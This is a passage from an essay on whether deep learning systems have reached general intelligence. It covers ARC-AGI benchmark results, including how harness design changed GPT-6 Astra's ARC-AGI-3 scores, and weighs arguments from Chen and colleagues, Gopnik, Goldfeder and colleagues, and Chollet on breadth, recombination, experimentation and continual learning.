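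Version 2 of the ARC benchmark took longer to beat. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). These results did not come only from the largest companies' models.

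ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of its benchmark as tests of "passive" ability, because the solver receives all the evidence at once. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. People can solve every game. The best model scored about 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

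### One model, two scores

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of version 3 games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the conventional program around the model. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, published the analysis.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects, and its private reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness retains that reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. In the table, reasoning effort is the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

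| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as the main lesson of the table. It also corrects a widely spread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

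TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no solutions to the games. It preserves what the network has produced, and the same network makes every move. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move, except what they had written on a notepad, would also play badly, and the people who took the test had no such handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on Sol. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so the settings can't account for Astra's score unless the model had also improved. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies, but 99.9% is fair evidence of what a system built on deep learning can do.

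*Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The claim still needs an independent check because it concerns the developers' own product. If it is right, some of the apparent progress between July and September came from better harnesses.

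How Astra played matters as much as its score. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, which control moved what, and which steps to take next. In a separate test with a tool for running code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards and to check its predictions against what happened. Zenil and colleagues say that a system needs to build explicit models and test what follows from them. Astra did something very like this, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

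Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that people would still need fewer actions than AI. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize has acknowledged that its prediction failed.

Even so, it does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and its games have closed rules and goals, unlike most of life. The score also counts the actions Astra took in the games but leaves out its training on trillions of words, and possibly many practice games, which Chollet's definition includes.

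OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal. In *AI #197*, Zvi thought it had become smarter but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. That is one user's impression, but it shows that a perfect score on these games is weak evidence of how well a model does other tasks.

ARC Prize's September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes Astra as a step change in the abilities of leading models but says it is not AGI. The post is a better guide to his present position than his statement that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet said this in 2024, when he was complaining that language models had crowded out other research.

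### Breadth and depth

By the third definition, general intelligence has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a system is generally intelligent if it has enough breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They judge "enough" by comparison with people, and since no individual person knows everything or makes no mistakes, they do not require this of a machine either.

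Erika Johnson, who writes for the university where all four work, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four argue that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

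On this definition, premise 4 is false, because a system qualifies by what it can do across many fields, whether or not it does so by rearranging existing information. Most of the replies are therefore objections to the definition's reliance on behaviour.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to judge language models by the outward signs of intelligence, because engineers build them to produce those signs. He concedes that the objection loses its force where the output either works or doesn't, since a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to tell from one that can. The same exception would cover proofs that Lean has checked and games that a model has won. His objection therefore considerably weakens the evidence from conversation, but it weakens the evidence from mathematics and programming much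 less.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, argues that people and models are not comparable black boxes, because nobody fully understands how a human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting words. In his view, this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But predicting words is the training objective, which doesn't explain how the trained network works. Knowing that the network studied by Nanda and colleagues had learned to fit sums did not explain how it added numbers. They explained that by finding the trigonometry it used, and nobody has a comparable explanation of a large model.

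The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so behaviour alone can't define intelligence. This seems right, but real models are not look-up tables. Covering every possible 100-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, and models can store only a tiny part even of their training text. Maudlin thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can pass such tests without a table, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

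The levels may also mislead. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns against assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful test of a fluent language model. A person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't test, but a model may have learned only to answer that type of question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that definitions based on performance are so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

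### People recombine too

Defenders of deep learning often argue that general intelligence can't require more than reorganising existing information, because people do no more than that themselves. Children learn their language from other speakers, and scientists learn their methods from teachers and textbooks. Darwin combined what he had read in Malthus about population growth with what breeders knew about selecting animals.

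This reply is strong against the wide sense of premise 4, in which working out the consequences of what one has learned counts as rearrangement. Mathematicians do this, so a critic who accepts that they are intelligent can't use "rearrangement" in this sense to exclude machines.

This argument is weaker as a defence of models trained only on text. Darwin also had five years of observations from the voyage of the *Beagle*, some of which nobody had recorded before. When books don't settle a question, people can collect new evidence, as they could by running the coffee trial. This difference is in where people get their information, not in how they process it, so it matters much more for pretraining than for systems that can act.

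The reply also doesn't show that people and models recombine equally well. In the tests of altered problems and the orbit experiments, models failed where a person with the same knowledge might have succeeded. But these results cover only specific models and tasks, and several of those models have since been replaced by better ones. Premise 4 depends on a lasting difference in kind, which a list of such failures can't establish.

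### Children as experimenters

Alison Gopnik, one of the four researchers who classed large models with writing and markets as cultural technologies, has proposed such a difference between imitation, which passes on what a culture already knows, and innovation, which finds out something new about the world. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she gave the example of drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which usually goes with a compass, and a teapot, which has a round base that one can trace. Children mostly recognised that the teapot would work, and the language models of the time did worse.

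Alison Gopnik's favourite evidence is how children explore a machine they have never seen. In one well-known experiment, a box lights up when certain blocks are on top of it. Young children try different blocks and combinations until they work out which ones matter, choosing what to try next based on what they have just seen. A model that learns only from existing text cannot collect its own data in this way.

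Researchers can now give a model its own box to experiment with. Reinforcement learning already works this way, and ARC-AGI-3 is a harder version of Gopnik's box, with unknown controls and an unknown goal. Astra found the rules with fewer actions than most adults needed, so it is no longer plausible that systems built on deep learning can't learn by experiment at all.

Part of Gopnik's distinction still holds. Someone built each game so that a short series of actions would reveal its rules, and someone told Astra to play it. A child decides whether to play with the box or ignore it and explore the cupboard behind it. The child also remembers the next day how the box works.

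### Whether people are general

All these arguments treat people as the standard of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, deny that people are general in any meaningful way. They say that evolution specialised us for survival in the physical world, and that we fail to notice our limits because we can't perceive what we are missing. They consider people bad at chess, and Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, only less bad than the rest, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

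In 2025, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is success in every computable environment. In their view, the brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple counting supports this. A rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 50 yes/no questions has to cover 2⁵⁰ sets. Writing down a typical rule of this kind takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes, so no person could learn it.

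But no machine of ordinary size could learn many such rules either. If general intelligence means handling a fair share of all possible problems, then nothing has it or ever will, and asking whether deep learning can reach it is pointless. Any useful definition therefore has to choose which problems count. This is a better conclusion than the opinion, expressed in an older exchange about scaling on Steven Pinker's website, that the concept is meaningless. Legg and Hutter choose problems by simplicity, and Chollet chooses those within the range of human skills. People do well by both definitions because they evolved in a world with regularities.

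Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do tasks they can't. They would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea, but without human ability as the upper limit. They object to generality as a goal but not to deep learning, since they favour networks that learn from unlabelled data and model the world.

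### Abilities still in dispute

**Learning from few examples.** Language models need enormous amounts of text. One 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times the roughly 146 million words a person would hear in 20 years at 20,000 words a day. Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of objection, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took only one. That follows from their definition but not from Chollet's, which concerns how much learning it takes to reach a given level of skill.

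On ARC, trained systems can now learn a new rule from two to six examples, or a new game in fewer moves than most people need. The remaining difference from people is in how much experience a system needs before it can do this. That experience is hard to compare with a person's, because a child is born with what evolution has built in and then has years of sight and touch as well as words. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a blog post, claims that language models have made no progress at all on data efficiency or generalisation. That is hard to reconcile with scores rising from 24% to 91% in a year on puzzles whose rules the solver has not seen, even allowing for the specialised systems that produced the rise.

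**Lasting learning after release.** The same post lists continual learning as unsolved, and this claim is stronger. A released model's parameters stay fixed, so what Astra learns in a game does not change the network. It can write notes and programs, and a harness can save them for later, as people keep notebooks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system learns within a game, not whether it improves at a job over a year.

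*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a way to think about how much this matters. It separates a stock, the useful structure a system already has, from a flow, the rate at which it gains more. It defines the efficiency of learning as

gain in useful structure ÷ energy dissipated while learning

A model that no longer learns has a current learning efficiency of zero, but its intelligence is not zero. On this account, it resembles an expert who has stopped learning. This is a serious limitation when the expert has to adapt to a new job, but a smaller one when answering questions about an old job.

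**Choosing problems.** Chen and colleagues accept that current models do not form independent goals but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering correctly whenever anyone asks. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks it plausible that general intelligence involves forming new goals in response to new situations, and says they give hardly any argument against this.

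*A Matter of Time* (2026) notes that a system can become skilled on a fixed benchmark without any part in choosing the tasks. It proposes multiplying Chollet's efficiency, the gain in skill divided by the data, energy, development and time required, by a factor for how well the system maintains the conditions of its own existence. That makes sense for organisms, but it would give a brilliant scientific assistant a lower score for not having to keep itself alive, which seems a separate matter from whether it can find good questions.

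The little direct evidence on whether models can find good questions, including METR's recent tests, so far favours the critics. The models' successes in mathematics and physics came mostly on problems people had posed. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation, where the tester cannot write down the right answer in advance.
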